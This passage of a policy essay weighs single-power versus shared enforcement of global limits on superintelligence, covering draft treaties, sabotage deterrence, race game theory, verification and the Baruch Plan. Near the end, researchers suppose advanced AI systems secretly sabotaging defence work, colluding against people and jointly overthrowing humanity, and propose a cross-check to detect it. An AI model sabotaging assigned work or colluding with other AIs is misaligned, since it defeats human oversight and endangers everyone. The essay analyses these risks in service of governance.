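One of these is a reason for the enforcer to keep building. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If American enforcement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, building would become the greater danger and the United States should stop. Effective enforcement removes this motive for racing, so the self-defeat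 argument needs a different one, such as the fear of secret cheating or reluctance to give up an advantage.

The three dangers also persist to different degrees under a single enforcer. A rival that expects the enforcer to keep it permanently weaker has reason to attack, much as it would in a race. Loss of control becomes somewhat less likely even if the enforcer keeps building, because without a close competitor it can take its time, although it may not choose to. The enforcer's exemption from the limits concentrates power, and policing may concentrate it further, since a government that monitors every data centre gains surveillance powers even if it trains no models.

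In MacAskill and Hadshar's account, a lead in AI gives a project the power to stop others. The self-defeat argument reverses the order, with the power to stop others producing the lead. The two can be combined only if the enforcer runs an advanced AI project of its own. Enforcement would then help that project draw ahead by removing its competitors, though it would not make AI improve faster. Enforcement would probably also weaken the threat to withhold chip parts, because a state able to enforce limits worldwide would control much of the supply chain.

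Buterin comes closest to discussing enforcement itself. He objects to an idea he finds in discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that only a hegemon with universal surveillance can keep people safe. He argues that if the hegemon's own AI turned against people, nobody else could resist it, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system. He would rather make the world harder to attack, with more secure software and cleaner indoor air to protect against engineered diseases. *d/acc* (2025), his essay on this approach, lists "global human dictatorship" among the risks to avoid.

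Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about building one AI hegemon but doubts that defence is enough. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He wants limits on AGI to be coordinated internationally instead of enforced by a single state, and he regards such coordination as a hegemon only in the harmless sense that the United Nations Security Council is one.

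Buterin also ran polls on social media asking whether people would rather have advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. Delay won all nine polls, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. The samples were small and drawn from whoever saw his posts, but the results suggest that people who distrust an American monopoly might not trust an international one either.

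### Must, tends to, or may

The self-defeat argument can mean that enforcement by one power must end in power concentration, that it tends to, or that it may if nobody guards against it. None of these writers defends the first version. One enforcer that obeyed its own limits or gave up its position would be enough to refute it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, so the case shows only that a monopoly on a powerful weapon does not automatically lead to control over everyone else.

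Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about a race to superintelligence, writing that a successful American project "would likely undermine" liberal democracy. That judgment holds only if superintelligence is decisive, and the argument about enforcement has more steps that could fail. If each of its four premises were 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only about 41% likely.

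MacAskill and Hadshar argue that enforcement by one power may defeat its own purpose. They consider rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress fairly likely, but say only that they "cannot rule out" progress fast, sustained and concentrated enough to create a world government. They describe their recommendations as weakly held and their note as unfinished. Buterin goes somewhat further and sees a "pretty high risk" that relying on one AI hegemon would make people less safe, though he calls his arguments speculative. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, warns that concentrated power could be the "default path" but maintains that citizens and legislators can choose another.

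If a single enforcer were certain to concentrate power, nobody who wanted to prevent that could support one. If this outcome is only likely, supporters need to explain why their enforcer would be an exception. If it is merely possible, they can answer with safeguards, provided these work on a state stronger than all the others.

### Testing the premises

Each premise can fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

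| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Stopping every other state takes great superiority. | Would other states accept the enforcer as legitimate? Would they form coalitions against it? Willing compliance would reduce the strength it needs, and a hostile coalition would increase it. |
| That superiority requires frontier AI, so the enforcer keeps what it forbids. | Would the enforcer exempt itself, in law or in practice? |
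| With rivals stopped, the enforcer's lead grows. | Would enforcement lock in its AI lead? Would a rival go to war before the lead became decisive? |
| Nobody outside can check the enforcer, and only a few people inside can. | Could any rules bind it? How much power would policing AI give a small group at home? |

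## The case for enforcement shared among several powers

The self-defeat argument is about an enforcer that no other state can check. If two or more rivals enforced the limits on each other, each would be watched, and none could secretly keep building what it forbade to others. The public goods argument is also compatible with shared enforcement, since the United States and China each have enough at stake to contribute to enforcement. Supporters of shared enforcement disagree about how to achieve it. Some want a treaty run by the two leading powers, some expect each power to deter the other by threatening sabotage, and some hope that smaller countries can pressure both into stopping.

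### A treaty run by the United States and China

The most detailed plan is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its cap on training would bind both leading powers, and they acknowledge that this would give up the American lead in AI. An Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would run the agreement. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block the other's proposals. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. If a new method suddenly made small training runs dangerous, the director-general could lower the cap at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states could recommend amendments but could not vote on them, which raises the question of whether two joint enforcers would dominate everyone else.

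An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and agree in writing for any training run that needs approval, starting at about a week's work for 16 H100 chips. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only training methods from an approved list. The draft sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the main cap by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. States cannot recall these models, but they could limit how much people improve them.

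Each country would have 120 days to move its clusters of more than 16 H100s into monitored sites. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the main cap, so smaller ones are fairly safe to leave alone. But the limit is well below the size that Scher and colleagues are confident anyone can detect. They think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 of these chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

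Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so connecting them with slow cables would allow operators to run models but prevent most forbidden training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

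To help American and Chinese spies find hidden projects, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country could also request a surprise inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory.

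The summary is vague about force, but the article on Protective Actions lists cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, could act without asking the Council first. Except in an emergency, it would have to try sanctions and diplomacy before attacking. It would also have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so either of the two powers could block a finding against itself, leaving the other's possible response as the only real check on it.

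Leaving the treaty would be difficult, at least on paper. A state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and other states could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Nobody could force the United States or China to hand over its chips if it left, so the treaty would last between them only as long as both preferred it to a race.

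### Deterrence by sabotage

Two rivals can threaten each other's AI projects without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers are already in this position. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. One state's superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not that state kept control of it, so the rivals have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A government that understands this has good reason not to start such a project.

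They expect sabotage to escalate in steps. A state would begin with spying, go on to covert tampering and cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building only if these failed. To keep a clash from becoming a wider war, they recommend that governments make these steps clear in advance, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Unlike the proposal by Scher and colleagues, theirs doesn't require the two sides to agree on an inspectorate or a voting rule.

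The threat applies only to bids for dominance, above all projects in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors with little human involvement. It does not cap compute or ban research. States could keep training larger models, selling them and using them in their armed forces. The paper urges the United States to compete in all these areas, including by making more chips at home and securing its supply of drones. However, it also recommends that states keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile smaller countries, much as they guard nuclear material.

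Deterrence of this kind needs no dominant power, but it needs rivals to recognise the same danger signs. These are harder to spot than a nuclear test, because a company can give AI a little more of its research each month without crossing an obvious line. A government might attack a harmless project or wait too long, and the threats might make war more likely. Deterrence also does little to prevent loss of control when the two sides advance together. If neither expects the other to pull far ahead, neither has reason to sabotage the other's projects, and both may end up with systems they cannot control.

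Wang, a co-author of the paper and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called on AI researchers to change course, which threats between governments can bring about only indirectly.

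### Pressure from middle powers

Under a third plan, smaller countries would act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, considers countries that cannot win an AI race or stop one alone. Currently, such a country can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower still respects its independence after winning. The paper proposes that these countries instead form a coalition to ban the development of superintelligence.

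Members would accept the ban themselves. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. The agreement would list which kinds of AI research are violations and set a penalty for each, rising from tighter export controls through sanctions to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme case, members could treat a banned project as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would act together so that a superpower could not scare off the others by punishing one of them.

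The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union, Japan and Britain together would meet the economic condition easily, but they have under a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, which may be more worried about missing out on AI than about superintelligence.

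Some possible coalition members could seriously damage a superpower's AI industry. Scher and colleagues note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, that two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. But these suppliers' home countries rely heavily on the United States, which Taiwan and South Korea also need for their defence. Cutting off supplies would also hurt the two superpowers unequally. China already cannot buy ASML's best machines and is building its own chip industry, whereas the leading American designers depend on chips made with those machines. A coalition strong enough to slow both countries might slow the United States first and so help China catch up. To avoid this, it would have to put pressure on China in other ways, such as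 closing its markets to Chinese goods.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

All three plans depend on how badly governments want superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state is better off racing, whatever the other side does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that this is true only under some conditions. In its model, two states, one of which may be ahead, each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. A state that pauses takes no such risk and can still reach superintelligence later, but is less likely to get there first.

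Four things determine the best choice:

- the size of the leader's advantage in AI;
- how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
- how uncertain the two states are about whether and when anyone can build it.

The harm from losing control of an AI matters most because it can far exceed the value of winning, and because it falls on both states, whoever built the AI.

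A simplified version with invented odds shows how the harm from losing control affects the decision. Two equally matched states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If only one races, suppose it has a 90% chance of winning, but a 15% chance of then losing control of its AI. If losing control does harm *C*, racing is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 2. So if a government thinks losing control would be more than about twice as bad as winning would be good, it does better to pause, provided its rival pauses too.

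Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify, because the state that pauses has only a one in ten chance of winning and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%. It makes sense only if *C* is above about 22. When *C* is between 2 and 22, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. If the loser received half the value of the prize, both thresholds would fall, to about 0.5 and 10. This suggests that a credible promise to share the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to reach.

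The full model also allows for unequal rivals, and Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call strategic worlds:

| Strategic world | What the two states do | What enforcement would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because losing control would cost so much that racing offers nothing worth the risk. | Very little |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat. | Proof that the other side has stopped |
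| Subversion | The leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The state behind races to overtake it. | Pressure on the state that is behind |
| Preemption | Both race, because they fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe. | Penalties large enough to make racing unattractive to both |

Roussel and colleagues describe the worlds but do not discuss enforcement, so the last column is an inference. It suggests that shared inspection works best in the Trust world, which has the same logic as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A single strong enforcer that obeyed its own limits would be most useful in the Subversion world. In the Preemption world, neither leading state wants a pause, so neither is likely to volunteer to enforce one, and any pressure would have to come from outside.

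Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level, since a small gain in speed could then decide the race. Greater certainty that superintelligence is achievable also encourages racing. If experts became convinced that it was only a few years away, governments might worry more about losing control of it but also be more tempted to build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an earlier model in which knowing more about a rival's progress can also make a race more dangerous. This complicates the case for inspections, although learning that a rival has stopped should have a very different effect from learning that it is close behind.

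Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving, because people are more worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium and carried out that poll, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. The evidence is also about the public, but the model depends on how leaders weigh the risks. After his November meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (quoted by Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

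### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

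Neither government explained what counted as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. For the channel to work, both governments would have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Such reporting would help any later attempt at shared limits, but the agreement doesn't require it.

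The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" without saying what they would be.

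Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen meeting limits AI development in either country. Both governments could keep humans in charge of every major military decision and still train any model they liked. Bessent treated the military understanding as separate from the AI race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". Three days before the meeting, his government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

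The talks resemble the earliest steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, which include hotlines that governments could set up before any treaty. The first stage of their plan is a joint declaration ruling out some uses of AI, building on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricted AI control over nuclear weapons. As Bessent describes the Shenzhen talks, they would extend that principle to other major military actions, but the two governments would still have to put it in writing. A cap on training comes several stages later in the plan.

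Few analysts expect the talks to get that far soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and Roussel and colleagues find a race most likely in that situation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But Chan thinks Trump is more willing to allow the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead.

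## The case against global limits of any kind

Trump may be willing to talk to China because he thinks the United States is ahead, but he also gives that lead as a reason to refuse global limits. Other opponents of limits say that nobody could check whether rivals were complying, that an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere would be more dangerous than AI, or that freely available models already prevent any one country from dominating. These reasons can conflict, because people who oppose limits so that the United States wins the race want an outcome that people who fear concentrated power are trying to avoid.

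### National advantage

On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle" it, according to Anews. Hürriyet Daily News notes that he has often warned that international rules could hold his country back in its race with China. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in a September call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he dismissed the fear of AI taking over as a "hoax" and said critics were helping the technology's opponents, who might include China.

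David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI "czar" until May 2026 and still co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said in June that America led by six to nine months and that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He feared that America could lose the race if a regulator approved AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In September he predicted that if American companies paused, the Chinese "will race ahead" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

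Sacks does not mind companies slowing down by choice. When Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower progress, he told them to "go ahead", since their companies set the frontier. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reports that he suspected them of wanting regulation to protect their market position.

A short lead is a good reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse a limit that would stop both countries at once and leave the lead roughly unchanged. Sacks's argument therefore also depends on the claims that China would not join such an agreement and that nobody could tell whether China was cheating.

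Chinese responses give some support to the claim that China would not join global limits. Asked about calls to slow frontier AI, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests. Chinese commentators saw the calls as an attempt to contain their country. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

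Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to determine the pace of AI development. Both men advise on policy but do not speak for the government.

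Beijing does want some kind of regulation. Premier Li Qiang warned in June that the world risked "losing control" of AI if governments regulated it too slowly (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, 2026). Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin only once the United States showed that safety rules also bound its own companies. The condition might be sincere or an excuse for delay, and nobody has tested it by offering China a cap that binds both countries. Sacks said China had "already rejected" a slowdown, but it was rejecting Amodei's proposal, which came with tighter controls on chip sales to China.

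The argument from national advantage gives a government no reason to oppose being the dominant enforcer itself, since limits that stopped everyone else would benefit it. American officials already restrict China's access to chips, and they could use the same reasoning to restrict its AI development. China's complaint about containment likewise counts against an American enforcer, but not necessarily against a Chinese one.

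### Verification

In September Sacks also argued on Fox News that the United States could not check China's compliance with an AI agreement the way it had checked Soviet promises about nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was reversing "trust, but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote to Mikhail Gorbachev. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its weapons. Satellites could also count missile silos and submarines, which are large and have no civilian use.

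Data centres are large, but a satellite photograph reveals little about what they are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a warning about limits on work that looks like ordinary research. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded a vast germ weapons programme after signing it.

Scher and colleagues propose inspections of what the chips are doing, so AI need not be as hard to police as germ weapons. But much of the equipment is still in prototype, so Sacks is right that nobody could verify a cap with confidence today, though that doesn't make verification impossible.

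He also accepts some promises that he cannot verify. In May he cited the 2024 understanding on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons as a success in talks with China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. No foreign inspector can check the software in either country's nuclear command system, but the promise is still useful because neither side would gain much by breaking it.

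How much verification a limit needs therefore depends on what a state could gain by cheating. Suppose a state gains 1 by keeping an agreement, loses 5 if it is caught cheating, and gains 10 if it cheats undetected. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 60%. If undetected cheating gains it 100, the chance of detection must be about 94% to deter it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Sacks's objection is strongest if AI is decisive. He regards the alarm about AI as "a panic", so he needs to explain why a little Chinese cheating would be so harmful. He could answer that AI might decide economic and military competition without ever escaping human control.

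A lone enforcer would have as much trouble detecting cheating as a treaty's inspectors, and its mistakes could do more harm. A treaty may collapse if inspectors cannot tell who is cheating, whereas a dominant enforcer might attack a country that had complied. This is a strong objection to such an enforcer now, but better verification tools could remove it.

### Liberty

Buterin's distrust of a single dominant AI power extends to international bodies. In 2023 he discussed a proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. According to BlockTempo, he thought it might turn into a minimal world government, and that people did not seem to trust any particular way of running one.

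Enforcing global limits would require an authority able to watch and shut down every large computer in the world. Critics worry that it could also use that ability to spy on political opponents or win a trade dispute. People can flee a bad national government, and its rivals may outlast it, but no one could flee a bad worldwide authority.

Some forms of enforcement don't involve such powers. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants around the world, and they can only report what they find. The liberty argument therefore applies much less to a body like this than to one that can bomb a data centre. But someone else has to act on the inspectors' reports, and the problem returns if only one state is strong enough to do so.

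If uncontrolled AI is unlikely to kill everyone, the enforcing power is the greater danger. The liberty argument is the only one of these that is an objection in principle to a dominant enforcer. Better inspection technology would increase that danger by giving the enforcer more power over everyone else. A trustworthy government would not remove it, because its successors would inherit the same powers.

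### Building defences instead

Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists four kinds of defence: physical protection, such as fortifications and satellite internet that is hard to knock out; protection against disease, such as faster vaccine development; secure software; and tools that help people recognise false information.

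Limits reduce the number of people who can attack, while defences reduce the harm an attack does. If each person infected with an engineered virus would normally infect three others, and cleaner indoor air prevents 70% of infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to know who made the virus or watch any laboratory. Buterin also thinks easily defended places, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to be freer because people there do not need a powerful protector.

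Another invented example shows how good the defences would have to be. Suppose 1,000 groups have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 63%. Limits that left only ten groups with the means would cut it to 1%. Defences that made every attempt ten times less likely to succeed would cut it to about 10%. To match the limits, they would have to make every attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. So defences can replace limits only if they are very good or few people want to attack.

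In *d/acc*, Buterin would supplement defences first by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would keep a worldwide pause in reserve. The pause would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh permission every week from several international bodies, and no one could authorise one device without authorising all the others, as Bitcoinist explains. Governments would make the important decisions before the danger arrived. When a critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, Buterin replied that it was easier than other pauses because the hardware would enforce it, according to Coinlive.

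This chip lock would be a global limit, so Buterin does not oppose every kind. It is designed so that an enforcer could not shut down everyone else's chips while keeping its own running. But a state with influence over chipmakers might secretly order chips without the lock, and chips already in use don't have it. Other countries would still need to inspect the factories.

### Diffusion

Some people expect open models, whose weights anyone can download, to prevent domination without the need for any rules. Once a developer has published a model, people can run it on their own machines, and no foreign government can switch it off. On this view, limits might do harm by protecting the companies and countries that are already ahead.

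The Chinese government uses similar language. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open models. Qi quotes JPMorgan analysts who thought two released in summer 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were close to the American frontier. Estimates of how far open models lag behind differ, however.

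Diffusion can also serve a country's ambitions. Bessent wants more American open models to counter China's, according to the Associated Press. Countries that adopt either side's models rely on foreign companies for new ones, because publishing a model does not give others the means to build its successor. These countries may also lack the chips to run the models at scale. If everyone had the same model, the United States could still run about five times as many copies as China, judging by Segal's estimates of their computing power.

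If powerful models were already on millions of computers, a dominant enforcer could do little about them. This practical objection would no longer apply if states stopped the publication of such models early enough. An enforcer could also allow open models below a cap.

### When attack is easier than defence

Spreading AI gives attackers and defenders the same tools, so it protects people only where defence is at least as easy as attack. An engineered virus can spread around the world before anyone has made enough vaccine. Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, if defences tend to keep up with attacks. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments did not stop risky laboratory work on viruses, let alone invest heavily in defences.

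Defences are even less reliable if the attacker is an AI that has escaped human control. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points out in the same discussion that people would depend on the most advanced AI systems to invent the defences. If those systems were working together against people, they could secretly do the job badly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that a company could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that this would be enough to turn a company's leaders against an AI they trusted.

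An unregulated race could also produce the single winner that opponents of a dominant enforcer fear. Kokotajlo expects power to concentrate as AI speeds up research, partly because companies may merge. He thinks a company with a safe AI could not protect people from a rival's dangerous AI if the safe company were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making AI safe would delay a careful company by longer than that.

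Buterin replies that if the strongest AI could turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest could install air filters and sensors in buildings by then. Davidson adds that a hostile AI would need years to build physical strength, so a six-month delay might not matter. He sees this as a reason not to merge the leading AI projects into one. Both replies hold only if at least one powerful AI remains on people's side. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, warns that several uncontrolled superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

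Trump and others who want their own country to win would not mind a single winner if it were theirs. A single winner is a much bigger problem for people who oppose limits for the sake of liberty, because it could have all the power of a global enforcer without any agreement restraining it. That does not mean one state should enforce limits. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). However, having more companies at the frontier would also mean having more companies to inspect.

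## Whether the enforcer would exempt itself

The second premise of the self-defeat argument is that an enforcer keeps the frontier AI it forbids to others. It can do this without cheating by writing itself an exception, promising to comply after everyone else has, leaving its armed forces and spies outside the rules, or saying that it needs frontier AI to catch violators. Governments have used exceptions, delays and military exclusions for other technologies, but the last justification is largely specific to AI.

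### Exceptions by name and by category

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the clearest example of such an exemption. It lets the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire any and must admit international inspectors. In return, the five agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but with no deadline. The world had roughly 38,000 warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s, and it still has about 12,000. Many of the other members resent this unequal treatment.

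A treaty on AI could create a similar exemption by allowing frontier training only in countries whose companies had trained a model above a certain size before a certain date. The size and date would determine which countries qualified, and the states that expected to qualify would probably write the treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts no country, since its cap would apply to the United States and China as well as everyone else.

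An enforcer can exempt itself less conspicuously by excluding a category of activity than by refusing all inspection. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan feared that nuclear inspections would burden their civilian industries but not their American competitors. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American nuclear facilities to the same inspectors, except those with direct national security significance. The offer addressed the commercial complaint but kept the American weapons programme outside inspection.

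Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) similarly excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, few of which could hope to dominate anyone through AI. Governments therefore seem to write such exclusions out of habit, whether or not they are powerful.

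According to the Act's preamble, a system with both military and civilian uses remains under the rules. Sorting systems by use works for a law about products, because regulators can ask what a product is for, but it would not work for a cap on training. The same frontier model can write advertisements and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. If the danger is loss of control, it begins when the model exists, whatever its official purpose. A state that excluded military projects from a cap could carry out any forbidden run in a defence laboratory, and secrecy would prevent other states from checking.

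### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had asked a panel of experts how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The experts concluded that inspections alone would fail because the same plants could supply both power stations and bombs. They recommended that an international body own the dangerous facilities. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the proposal, added stricter rules on punishment and took it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

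Under his plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its technical knowledge. But it would do so only after states had agreed on a system of control, got it working effectively and set punishments for violators, and the plan gave no date for this. Acheson's committee had told the secretary of state, when it sent him the experts' report, that the American government would decide for itself when to stop making bombs.

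Baruch also insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. This rule would have applied to the United States too, but the United States risked much less than the Soviet Union did because most members of the United Nations were friendly to it in 1946.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban making, keeping or using atomic weapons. Members would destroy all their bombs within three months of the convention taking effect and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any bombs. States would work out the system of control separately, and the veto would remain.

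Each side proposed an order of steps that would have left the other exposed until the plan was complete. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would give up its own bomb programme and let foreigners survey its uranium while the United States still had bombs and could refuse to take the next step. Even after disposing of its weapons, the United States would know how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would lose its bombs before inspectors could check what the Soviet Union was doing, and the Soviet army was the much larger force in Europe.

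The American fear was justified. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor began operating on Christmas Day 1946. Six days later the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The United States had tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and by 1948 it had about 50. Stalin might have rejected any plan that opened his country to inspectors, so a different order of steps might not have saved the talks. The plan does show that a government can sincerely offer to give up a weapon on terms that let it keep the weapon indefinitely.

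Some proposals for AI leave agreements with rivals until late in the process. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure its lead before offering rivals a deal. Belfield sets out five phases for a frontier AI project run by the United States and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. By then the allies would have a pilot project, larger investments and control of the remaining private efforts, all of which they would have to open to negotiation.

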